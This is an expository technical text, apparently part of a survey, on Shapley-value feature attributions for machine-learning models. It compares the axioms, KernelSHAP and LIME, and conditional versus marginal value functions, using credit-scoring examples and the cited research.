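Symmetry is harder to do without. Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value from three properties: the shares account for the whole prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model leaves that feature's marginal contributions the same or higher. They adapted a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young and argued that its symmetry axiom was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample. Take the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with all three features equal to 1, add the features in the fixed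 order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and credit each with the change in output when it is added. The last feature gets all the credit, yet this method has all three properties. The mistake doesn't change SHAP values, but it means that splitting joint gains equally is a separate assumption.

### The theorem needs a game to start from

All four axioms concern the value function $v$, not the model $f$ directly. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, point out that a game's values don't usually depend on data, whereas a model is trained on a particular distribution. A model also has no output for an incomplete input, so someone has to decide how to turn the model into a game, and Shapley's theorem doesn't determine that choice.

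In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show how much depends on this decision, using the example of a moving company that scores applicants on two yes-or-no features: being male and being a good lifter. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who lift well. Both give a score of 1 to a man who lifts well. The table shows the exact Shapley values for his score, first for being male and then for lifting.

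| Source of the absent values | Model that recommends every man | Model that recommends men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution given the present features | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.028 and 0.472 |
| Data, without regard to the present features | 0.10 and 0 | 0.050 and 0.450 |
| Data, with each feature drawn separately | 0.10 and 0 | 0.075 and 0.475 |
| All possible values, equally likely | 0.50 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

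Every row satisfies all four axioms. The two features play the same role in the model that recommends men who lift well, but they get equal shares only in the last row. In the other rows, being male gets a small share because 90% of applicants are male, so the feature barely distinguishes this man from the rest. These unequal shares don't violate the symmetry axiom, because the two features make different marginal contributions in those games.

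Sundararajan and Najmi tried to settle what the Shapley value leaves open by adding axioms about the model itself. They require, for instance, that switching a temperature feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves its share unchanged, and that raising a feature never lowers its share if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Given a baseline input, only the Shapley values of the baseline function satisfy these axioms along with linearity, dummy and symmetry.

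But if a proportionality axiom replaces the one about raising a feature, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies all the axioms. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the features' values, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Neither set of axioms is clearly better, and neither determines which baseline to use.

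### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians used the Shapley value to divide a regression's fit among its features well before anyone applied it to single predictions. They refitted the model on every subset of features. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague extended this approach to single predictions in 2009, again with a separate model for each subset.

Retraining quickly becomes impractical, because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided the full calculation by sampling. They used a single model and replaced absent features with values drawn uniformly at random. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), they argued for perturbing all subsets of the features, because changing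 one feature at a time misses interactions and redundancies.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their method to cover a wide range of other explainers. A year later, Lundberg and Lee presented the result as SHAP, with conditional expectations as the value function. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction with a sum of the form

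$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z'_1 + \dots + \phi_d z'_d,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. From 2009 to 2017 the averaging formula stayed the same, while the game changed from retrained models to random replacement values to conditional expectations.

### KernelSHAP and LIME term by term

Because SHAP and LIME share this linear form, Lundberg and Lee could ask which settings would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their answer is KernelSHAP, which minimises

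$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the surrogate has to match $v$ exactly at both. In practice, the program imposes both matches as constraints and fits the surrogate to $v$ at the other coalitions by weighted least squares.

| Part of the regression | LIME | KernelSHAP |
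|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Linear in $z'$ | Linear in $z'$ |
| Response | $f(z)$, the output for one altered input | $v(S)$, the value of a coalition |
| Weight | Falls with distance from the case | Highest for nearly empty and nearly full coalitions |
| Penalty | At most $K$ nonzero coefficients | None |
| Match at the case | Approximate | Exact |

LIME's and KernelSHAP's weights differ most for coalitions with few present features, which LIME treats as far from the case. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a single-feature coalition a weight of 0.1, the same as a coalition that lacks only one feature, while a five-feature coalition gets 0.0014. Coalitions at these two extremes show what a feature does when almost none or almost all of the others are present.

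The difference in response matters less when LIME takes many samples for each coalition, because the regression then in effect fits their average, which plays the role of $v(S)$. For numerical tables, however, that average isn't quite a value function. LIME replaces an absent feature with a value drawn from the bins that the case is not in, so the replacement still depends on the value it is meant to remove. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature.

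To see the effect of the weights, we can fit both regressions to the applicant's four conditional values: 50 for no features, 76 for income, 72 for balance and 80 for both. KernelSHAP has to satisfy $\phi_0 = 50$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 30$. Matching the value for income alone would require a coefficient of 26, and matching the value for balance alone would require 22. Together these exceed 30 by 18. Least squares subtracts half of the excess from each, giving 17 for income and 13 for balance.

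LIME's public code sets the kernel width to $0.75\sqrt{d}$, a little narrower than the width that Garreau and von Luxburg give. For two features, its default weights are 1 when both are present, about 0.64 when one is present and 0.41 when neither is. With those weights and no constraints, the coefficients are about 15 and 11, which add up to 26, and the surrogate predicts about 83 for an applicant who scores 80. Both fits use the same model and remove features in the same way.

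### Three choices behind an explanation

A method's name tends to cover several choices at once. To separate them, the table below orders the methods so that each differs from the one above it in exactly one of the three choices that Covert and colleagues distinguish.

| Method | Removal of features | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | Prediction | Leave one feature out |
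| PredDiff | Drawn given the present features | Prediction | Leave one feature out |
| SHAP, as first defined | Drawn given the present features | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Drawn given the present features | Error on one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Drawn given the present features | Average error on a dataset | Shapley value |

Explaining a model's loss instead of its output can reverse the sign of an explanation. If a high income raises the model's score for an applicant who later defaults, SHAP gives income a positive value, but LossSHAP gives it a negative one because the error grows. SAGE averages LossSHAP values over the whole dataset, so it is not a local explainer.

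The choice of summary also affects how much computation is needed. For a model with ten features, leaving out one feature at a time requires 11 coalition values, while an exact Shapley calculation requires all 1,024. Covert and colleagues still consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, because it divides up the entire total and accounts for interactions.

### A product of two features

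The effect of averaging is easiest to see in a model where nothing else is in doubt. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, with case $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. A lender might use this rule to approve only applicants with both a guarantor and a deposit. The full coalition is worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0.

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the case | 1 | 1 | 2 | How fast does the output change near the case? |
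| Leave one feature out | 1 | 1 | 2 | What is lost if only this feature goes? |
| Add one feature first | 0 | 0 | 0 | What does this feature achieve alone? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | What does this feature add on average if features join in a random order? |

For an applicant who asks what would happen without the guarantor, the guarantor's contribution is 1, because the loan would be refused. For one who has only a guarantor and asks whether that is enough, it is 0. It's hard to think of an applicant whose question has the answer 1/2, which is the guarantor's average effect when the guarantor and the deposit are added in a random order. Applicants don't acquire them that way, and the lender either approves the loan or refuses it.

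The case for 1/2 starts from a different task, dividing the output of 1 between the two features. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham introduce this problem in *The Shapley Value* with the same game, played by any number of players. Each player is essential, so each can claim to have contributed the whole amount, but there is only one unit to divide. If the shares must add up to 1 and the two features play identical roles, each must get 1/2. A chart that leads from an average score to an applicant's score needs shares that add up in this way. Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than several other methods. This is some evidence that people find the division natural, though it doesn't show that they need a division.

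A better argument for averaging comes from features that can replace each other. Suppose the lender accepts either a guarantor or a deposit, so that the model is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. An applicant who has both would still get the loan after giving up either one. Leaving out each feature in turn therefore assigns zero to both, even though the loan depends entirely on them. The next table compares this model with the product and with a simple average, and in each model the two features get the same number.

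| Model | Gradient | Leave one out | Add one first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Needs either: $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value is the only one of the four that gives both features some credit in every model, so averaging protects against missing a feature that matters. But it is also the only one that gives the same values for every model, so averaging hides what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant who sees 1/2 and 1/2 doesn't know whether they would lose the whole loan, half of the score or nothing by giving up the deposit.

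Single marginal contributions keep this information, and each can be used to answer a specific question. Teneggi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model's response to a patient depends on age once blood pressure and weight are known. They turn each question into a statistical test and prove that, for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, the corresponding marginal contribution bounds the test's expected p-value. The Shapley value also gives an upper bound, but for a test of one overall hypothesis. A doctor who wants to know about age in a particular situation should therefore look at the contribution for that situation rather than the average.

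### Other ways to weight or split the contributions

The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a measure of voting power, averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. It equals the Shapley value when there are two features, but the two can differ when there are more, as they do for the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$. Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's regression, without its penalty, returns each of the summaries below with the right weights.

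| Summary | Coalitions the regression fits | Each feature's number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | The full coalition and those that lack one feature | 1 | 3 |
| Add one first | The empty coalition and single features | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | All, with equal weight | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | All, with KernelSHAP's weights | 1/3 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, but when two features merge into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of their separate values. Suppose the lender combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a single column that is 1 when both are 1. The new column has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which equals 1/4 plus 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ summed to 2/3.

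This property is useful when the division into columns is arbitrary, as with the pixels of an image. But the explanation as a whole still depends on that division. The merger changes the value of the untouched feature $x_3$ from 1/4 to 1/2 under Banzhaf and from 1/3 to 1/2 under Shapley.

Teneggi and colleagues mention two broader families of alternatives. Semivalues, which include the Banzhaf value, keep symmetry but allow other weights for each coalition size. Random-order values keep efficiency but make some orders more likely than others, which makes sense if there is a reason for one feature to come before another.

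One can also keep efficiency and divide joint gains in proportion to what each feature achieves alone. Under the conditional function, income and balance are worth 26 and 22 alone, so the applicant's 30 points would split into 16.25 and 13.75 instead of 17 and 13. For the product, each feature achieves nothing alone, so the proportion is undefined.

Instead of splitting a joint effect, an explainer can report it separately. For two features, the interaction is

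$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

It equals 1 when the loan needs both features, 0 when the model averages them and −1 when either feature is enough, so it distinguishes the three models that have identical Shapley values. An interaction index extends this to more features by averaging such differences over coalitions. Sundararajan and Najmi cite one index inspired by the Taylor series. When this index reports single features and pairs, it assigns each single feature what that feature adds to the empty coalition and divides the rest among the pairs. For the lender's rule that needs both features, it assigns 0 to the guarantor, 0 to the deposit and 1 to having both, as one would hope.

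The extra detail makes the explanation longer. Ten features form 45 pairs, which is a lot for an applicant to read. Using pairs also doesn't remove the need to split credit. In the product of three features, no pair has any effect without the third feature, and the index gives 1/3 to each of the three pairs.

If a user only wants to know which features were enough for the prediction, an explainer can select a set of features without assigning shares. When the loan needs both the guarantor and the deposit, the smallest set that produces an approval contains both. When either is enough, the guarantor alone and the deposit alone are equally good answers. Covert and colleagues warn that selection methods may then report only one, and the applicant could wrongly conclude that the other had no effect.

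## Conditional expectation: what the known features tell us about the prediction

The Shapley value requires a value for every coalition of features. The conditional value function, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, assigns each coalition $S$ the average model output among people who share the case's values for the features in $S$. This average is also the best guess of the score for a bank clerk who knows the scoring model perfectly but sees only the features in $S$ on an application.

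"Best" here means having the smallest expected squared error. For any guess $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(v(S)-c\bigr)^2 .$$

The clerk's guess $c$ doesn't affect the variance, which is the spread of scores among applicants who match on the known features. The other term is zero only if $c = v(S)$. Of the bank's five high earners, one scores 60 and four score 80, so guessing their average score of 76 gives a mean squared error of 64. The marginal value function gives a guess of 70, which has a mean squared error of 100.

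Squared error is a choice, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) note in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the conditional median may also be appropriate. For the applicant with a high income and a high balance, the median is 50 when no features are known and 80 in every other case, so income and balance would get 15 points each instead of the 17 and 13 they get with the expectation. Aas and colleagues prefer the expectation because it summarises the whole distribution and is the usual estimator in prediction. The expectation is a sensible convention, but Shapley's axioms don't require it.

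The clerk's guesses are also consistent as information arrives. After seeing a high income, the clerk guesses 76. The balance then turns out to be high four times in five, which raises the guess by 4, or low, which lowers it by 16, so on average the guess doesn't change. A clerk who guessed 70 after seeing the high income would expect to raise the guess by 6 on average, and so should have guessed 76 already. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Covert and colleagues that only the conditional function is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

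### Solving the two examples

In Example 1, the score is three times the income, the applicant's income is 2 and the rent is 1. The correlation is 0.8, so a clerk who sees only the rent expects an income of 0.8.

| Features the clerk sees | Expected income | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 6 |
| Rent | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Income and rent | 2 | 6 |

Income adds 6 when it joins first and $6 - 2.4 = 3.6$ when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4.8. Rent adds 2.4 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1.2. The two values add up to 6, the gap between this applicant's score and the average. Rent gets a fifth of that gap even though the model never uses it.

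This doesn't break the dummy axiom. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* points out that the axiom is about the value function $v$ rather than the model $f$. The rent isn't a dummy in $v$, because it changes the clerk's guess.

The same paper gives a formula for any linear model with two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If $i$ is one of the features and $j$ is the other, it amounts to

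$$\phi_i = \beta_i\bigl(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, x_j\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\beta_j\, x_i .$$

With $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, rent gets $1.5\rho x_2$, so its credit depends on the population and on this applicant's rent. In a city where the correlation is only 0.2, the same applicant with the same score would get 0.3 for rent. If the applicant's rent were $-1$ and the correlation 0.8, rent would get $-1.2$ and income 7.2, which is more than the whole gap of 6, because a high income is less expected in someone who pays little rent.

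In Example 2 the two features are always equal, and the average output is 1/2 for all three models. Once the clerk learns that either feature is 1, the input must be $(1,1)$, where every model returns 1. Each feature therefore adds 1/2 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. Both features get a Shapley value of 1/4 in all three models, even though model A uses only $x_1$, model B uses only $x_2$, and model C would return 11 on the input $(1,0)$.

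### Models that agree on the data

These equal values follow from the definition. The conditional function averages model outputs only over inputs that occur, so two models that agree on those inputs have the same $v$ and the same Shapley values. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a stronger result for models that nearly agree. If $\phi_i^f$ and $\phi_i^g$ are the conditional Shapley values of models $f$ and $g$, then

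$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i}\bigl(\phi_i^f - \phi_i^g\bigr)^2 \le \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X)-g(X)\bigr)^2 .$$

So the explanations differ, on average over the data, by no more than the predictions do.

Their example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are nearly copies of each other, and a third, $x_3$, that is independent of both. The models $(1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, all make almost the same predictions. At $\alpha = 0$ the model uses both copies equally, and at $\alpha = 1$ it ignores $x_2$. As the copies become exact, the conditional Shapley values approach $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for every $\alpha$. This is convenient for a bank that retrains its model every month, because the explanations would stay the same if a new model shifted weight from one copy to the other without changing anyone's score.

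But a programmer couldn't use these values to find out which column the model uses, or to predict what the model will do if the data change. Suppose the bank in Example 2 redesigns its form, and some applicants now have $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Model A would give them 1, model B 0 and model C 11, even though the three models had identical explanations before the change.

The protection also weakens for inputs that are rare but possible. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that someone can manipulate conditional Shapley values by changing a model only where data are scarce. Suppose one input in a thousand in Example 2 is $(1,0)$, with the rest split evenly between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If we raise model A's output on that rare input from 1 to 1,001, the explanation for $(1,1)$ changes from about 0.25 and 0.25 to about 0.75 and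 −1.25. The inequality still holds, because such a large change makes the expected squared difference between the models large even though the input is rare. This manipulation is harder when a model outputs probabilities, at least for explanations of common inputs, because no output can change by more than 1.

### The argument from partial knowledge

Aas and colleagues argue for the conditional function in four steps:

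1. The value $v(S)$ should resemble the model's output for the case when we know only the features in $S$.
2. The best guess of that output, in squared error, is the conditional expectation.
3. Features in real data are very rarely independent, so the marginal function generally gives a different number.
4. Shapley values computed from the marginal function are therefore inaccurate, and can be badly wrong when the dependence is strong.

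Taufiq and colleagues, following Janzing and colleagues, dispute the first step. They hold that $v(S)$ should capture the effect of fixing the features in $S$ at the case's values. Learning that an applicant's rent is 1 changes the income we expect, but typing a 1 into the rent field doesn't. If "present" means "set" rather than "known", the conditional expectation is the wrong quantity and the rest of the argument fails.

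Experiments that take conditional Shapley values as the truth show how much the two versions differ, but they can't settle which one a local explainer should approximate. Aas and colleagues simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their methods for estimating these values were more accurate than KernelSHAP, which treats features as independent, once the correlations exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a model built from decision trees, KernelSHAP's mean absolute error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

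They also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted probability of default most under their method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. No one knows the true conditional values for these data, but a loan officer would tell this customer opposite things about these features depending on the method.

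Later work on estimation mostly assumes the first step. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form "standard in Shapley value-based explainability", and the software paper *shapr* (2025) warns that marginal values are known to be misleading when features are highly dependent. The conditional form is standard in the definitions used by researchers in this area, but the most widely used package implements the marginal version.

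### The argument from equal behaviour

Frye and colleagues argue that two models that agree on all real data, like those in Example 2, should get the same explanation of their behaviour. Such models treat everyone identically, so any bias in the decisions of one is also in the decisions of the other. Conditional Shapley values guarantee that the explanations are the same.

Marginal Shapley values can differ between two models that give everyone the same score. If a person's sex can be worked out from the other features, a developer can replace the sex column in the formula with that calculation. Everyone's score stays the same, but the marginal Shapley value for sex is now exactly zero.

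Another premise of the argument is that nothing in training controls what a model returns for unrealistic inputs. An explainer that uses those outputs may be explaining noise. This is a good reason for caution with a neural network, but a weaker one with a short linear formula, whose behaviour on any input is easy to check.

Frye and colleagues used census data to test the argument about hidden dependence. They trained a neural network on 1994 records of 49,000 people to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and it was right 85% of the time. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The new model was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the conditional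 values remained similar to the original model's.

The retrained model no longer responds to the sex column, but its decisions have hardly changed. A regulator who wants to know whether the column affects the output needs the marginal value, which is zero. That zero would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether men and women get different decisions, though comparing the two groups' decisions directly would be simpler than using an explainer.

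In another experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the right explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the points, the first five features read the opposite value instead. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal method fails here because it mixes features from different points, which creates new outliers whether or not the first five features are involved.

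This is strong evidence for anomaly detection, where the relationships between features are what matter, but weaker evidence for credit scoring, where each feature may have its own effect.

Frye and colleagues also measured how well each value function estimates the model's output from partial inputs. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights.

| Dataset | Marginal function | Learned conditional function |
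|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (a sea snail) | 0.0647 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0121 |

The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so the conditional averages could be calculated directly. Their error was 0.0436, which means the learned function was close to the best possible. On the digits, the marginal function's error was almost four times as large, because random mixtures of pixels rarely look like digits.

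### When the values describe the data

If a model predicts accurately enough, its conditional Shapley values also describe how the features relate to the actual outcome. Suppose $f(x)$ equals the true probability of the outcome $y$ given all the features. Then averaging $f$ over the unknown features, given the known ones, yields $v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$, which is what a perfect model trained on the features in $S$ alone would predict. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a similar result for numerical outcomes. If the outcome is the model's output plus noise independent of the features, the conditional explanations of the model and of the outcome are the same.

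Frye and colleagues checked this on the drug data, where the task was to predict whether people had taken LSD, given their use of ten other drugs. They trained one random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on all ten features and computed its conditional Shapley values. This forest was right 82% of the time. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and used its accuracy as the subset's value, much as Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague had done in 2009. Averaged over the dataset, the Shapley values from the two procedures agreed. So a researcher can learn which features predict an outcome without retraining anything, provided the model is accurate.

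Predicting an outcome is different from affecting it. Frye and colleagues give a made-up example with two features, which can be thought of as disease severity and treatment intensity. Severe cases usually get intensive treatment, and at any given severity the treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. Averaged over the dataset, treatment has a positive conditional value and a negative marginal one. Frye and colleagues treat the negative value as an error, because they read these averages as each feature's share of the model's accuracy, and knowing the treatment helps predict who dies. But it helps mainly by revealing who is severely ill, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the positive value that treatment raises the risk of death.

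### Credit for features the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional Shapley values misdescribe the model. One of their examples uses the model $f(x,y) = y^2$, which ignores $x$. Almost all inputs are $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. The input being explained is $(5,5)$, which is extremely rare and has an output of 25. Either feature alone identifies this input, so each gets half of the gap between its output and the average, about 11.25. An analyst who had required that $x$ play no role in the model would wrongly conclude that it did.

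The conditional method also gave credit to the seven unused features in a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. Only three of the model's ten features had nonzero coefficients: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement.

Attributions based on conditional expectation can even have the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f(x,y) = 100x + y$, where the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. Suppose $x$ records a steady job and $y$ a guarantor. Someone with a steady job gets about $-7.9$ for having a guarantor, and would get $+16.1$ for not having one. An applicant might take this as advice to drop the guarantor, which would lower the score by one point. This happens because everyone without a guarantor in these data has a steady job, so knowing that an applicant has no guarantor raises the expected score.

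The usual reply is that these credits measure information. Frye and colleagues say conditional values represent the model's dependence on a feature's information content, as opposed to its algebraic dependence on the feature. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) repeats this interpretation and mainly uses conditional functions. On this view, rent gets 1.2 in Example 1 because knowing the rent helps predict the score.

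Some audits need exactly this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, which let lenders discriminate by race without asking about it. A model that uses postcodes can discriminate in the same way, and a conditional method can give race credit even if race does not appear in the model's formula.

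The reply works as long as users read the numbers as information. It fails when a bank tells an applicant that the rent "contributed" 1.2 points, because most people would take that to mean a different rent would have changed the score. Credit for sex or race doesn't prove discrimination either. Even if a model uses only income, sex will get some credit wherever men and women earn different amounts, and deciding whether using income is then acceptable takes a legal or moral argument.

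*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. For two features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of two causal explanations, one in which $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ causes $x_1$. In Example 1, one explanation would give income 6 and rent 0, and the other would give income 3.6 and rent 2.4, so the averages are 4.8 and 1.2. This is a good argument against reading the values as effects, but not against reading them as information, because a clerk can infer someone's income from their rent without believing that rent causes income.

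Even as a measure of information, the Shapley value can give credit to features that add nothing to what the others tell us. It averages over situations in which the clerk doesn't know the other features, while the model always has all of them. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), $x_1$ influences $x_2$, $x_2$ influences $x_3$, and only $x_3$ directly influences the outcome, so the other two add nothing once we know $x_3$. If the value of a coalition is the variance it explains across the dataset, the Shapley values are still 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Someone choosing which features to keep would do better to look at what each adds when all the others are present, which is zero for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

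### When every value is unique

Sundararajan and Najmi point out another problem with computing conditional averages directly from a table of data. Continuous measurements rarely repeat. If no other patient has exactly the same value as the case for any feature, every coalition except the empty one matches only the case itself. The first feature to join then gets credit for the whole gap and the others get none, so averaging over all orders gives every feature equal credit. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, body mass index and sex got identical credit, although the model ignores sex.

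One can instead average over patients with similar values. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as similar if they differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each known feature. The two thresholds gave different credits, and there was no clear way to choose between them.

This is mainly an estimation problem. In Example 1, no two applicants have exactly the same rent, but the expected score at a rent of 1 is still 2.4, because we know the distribution. With real data, we have to model that distribution, so the explanation depends on a second model as well as the one being explained.

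### Adding an unused feature to the list

Because conditional Shapley values credit a feature for the information it carries, they also depend on which features are included. Kumar and colleagues analyze the case where one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose the bank stores each applicant's income twice and the model ignores the copy. For the applicant with a high income and a high balance, the conditional Shapley values change as follows.

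| Features on the list | Balance | Each income column | All income columns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and income | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Balance, income and one copy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Balance, income and nine copies | 5.6 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Balance adds 22 if it joins before every income column and 4 otherwise. The more copies of income there are, the less often balance joins first. The model and its score of 80 stay the same. With nine copies, balance would rank first, although income matters more to the score. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn of this effect in data with many dependent features, where useful features can rank at the bottom because they share credit.

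A feature that means nothing in itself can have the same effect. Suppose we add a customer number to Example 1. It identifies the applicant, so anyone with the number and access to the bank's records can predict the score exactly. The Shapley value for income falls from 4.8 to 2.6 and the value for rent falls from 1.2 to 0.8, while the customer number gets 2.6.

This dependence on the list also explains an apparent failure of additivity that Sundararajan and Najmi report. For the same rare case $(5,5)$, they explain $y^2$ with only $y$ on the list, which gives $y$ a credit of 22.5, and $x$ with only $x$ on the list, which gives $y$ no credit. When they explain the sum $x + y^2$ with both features on the list, $y$ gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. If both features are on the list from the start, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25. So additivity holds, but only for a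 fixed list. Explanations of the trees in a forest can't be added up if each one uses only the features in its own tree.

The choice of which features to list can decide the outcome of an audit. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly. An auditor who lists both will report a smaller attribution for the sensitive feature than one who leaves out the other, even though the decisions are the same. If one of the features is known to cause the other, asymmetric Shapley values can give all the shared credit to the cause, but this requires causal knowledge that the data don't contain.

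Another remedy is to group dependent features. Aas and colleagues add up the Shapley values within each group. This shortens the list but doesn't remove the problem, since the total for income in the table still rises from 17 to 24.4. Miroshnikov and colleagues also consider treating each group as a single player. Income then gets 17 and balance 13 however many copies there are. This works well for exact copies, but with a correlation of 0.8, as between income and rent, someone has to decide whether the two belong together. An applicant whose features form one group also learns only their joint credit of 6.

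## Marginal expectation and fixed baselines: what happens when inputs are replaced

Conditional values give a feature credit for the information it carries about the other features, even if the model never uses it. To find out what the model does with each field of an application form, one can instead change the fields and run the model again. The marginal value function is the average output of such runs.

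### An experiment on the program's inputs

If a tester sets every balance to high in copies of the bank's ten past applications, the average score rises from 50 to 60. Income can't explain any of this rise, because the tester didn't change the incomes. Real applicants with a high balance score 72 on average, partly because most of them also have a high income.

The same experiment solves Example 1, where the score is three times the income and the applicant has an income of 2 and a rent of 1. In the last column, the absent values come from a single reference applicant whose income and rent are both 1.

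| Fields set to the applicant's values | Average score, other fields from the data | Score, other fields from the reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Income | 6 | 6 |
| Rent | 0 | 3 |
| Income and rent | 6 | 6 |

The marginal Shapley values are 6 for income and 0 for rent, compared with 4.8 and 1.2 under the conditional function. With the reference applicant as the baseline, the values are 3 and 0, because the two applicants' scores differ by only 3 points.

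The correlation between income and rent doesn't affect these numbers, so the applicant would get the same explanation in a city where the two were unrelated. For any linear model, the marginal Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr),$$

and with a baseline the reference value $x'_i$ takes the place of the average.

### Why the other inputs stay as they are

Janzing and colleagues argue that this experiment is the right way to drop a feature. They first distinguish an applicant's actual income from the number the program reads in the income field, although both are usually called "income". The two are normally equal, but a typing error can turn 50,000 into 80,000, which changes the score but not the applicant's actual income.

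Their next premise is that the inputs cause the output. This is trivially true of a program, which computes its output only from its inputs. It holds regardless of the causal relations in the world, even when the outcome being predicted causes the features, as a disease causes the symptoms used to diagnose it.

Setting one input therefore doesn't change the others. For example, a typing error in the income field leaves the balance field as it was. Each input depends only on the real quantity it records, and setting the input removes only that dependence.

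The last premise is that a feature's relevance to the output is the effect of changing its input. A present feature is then one that someone has set to the case's value, and the absent features keep their natural joint distribution. If $Y$ is the program's output, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})],$$

which is the marginal value function. The absent features stay correlated with one another and lose only their connection to the present ones.

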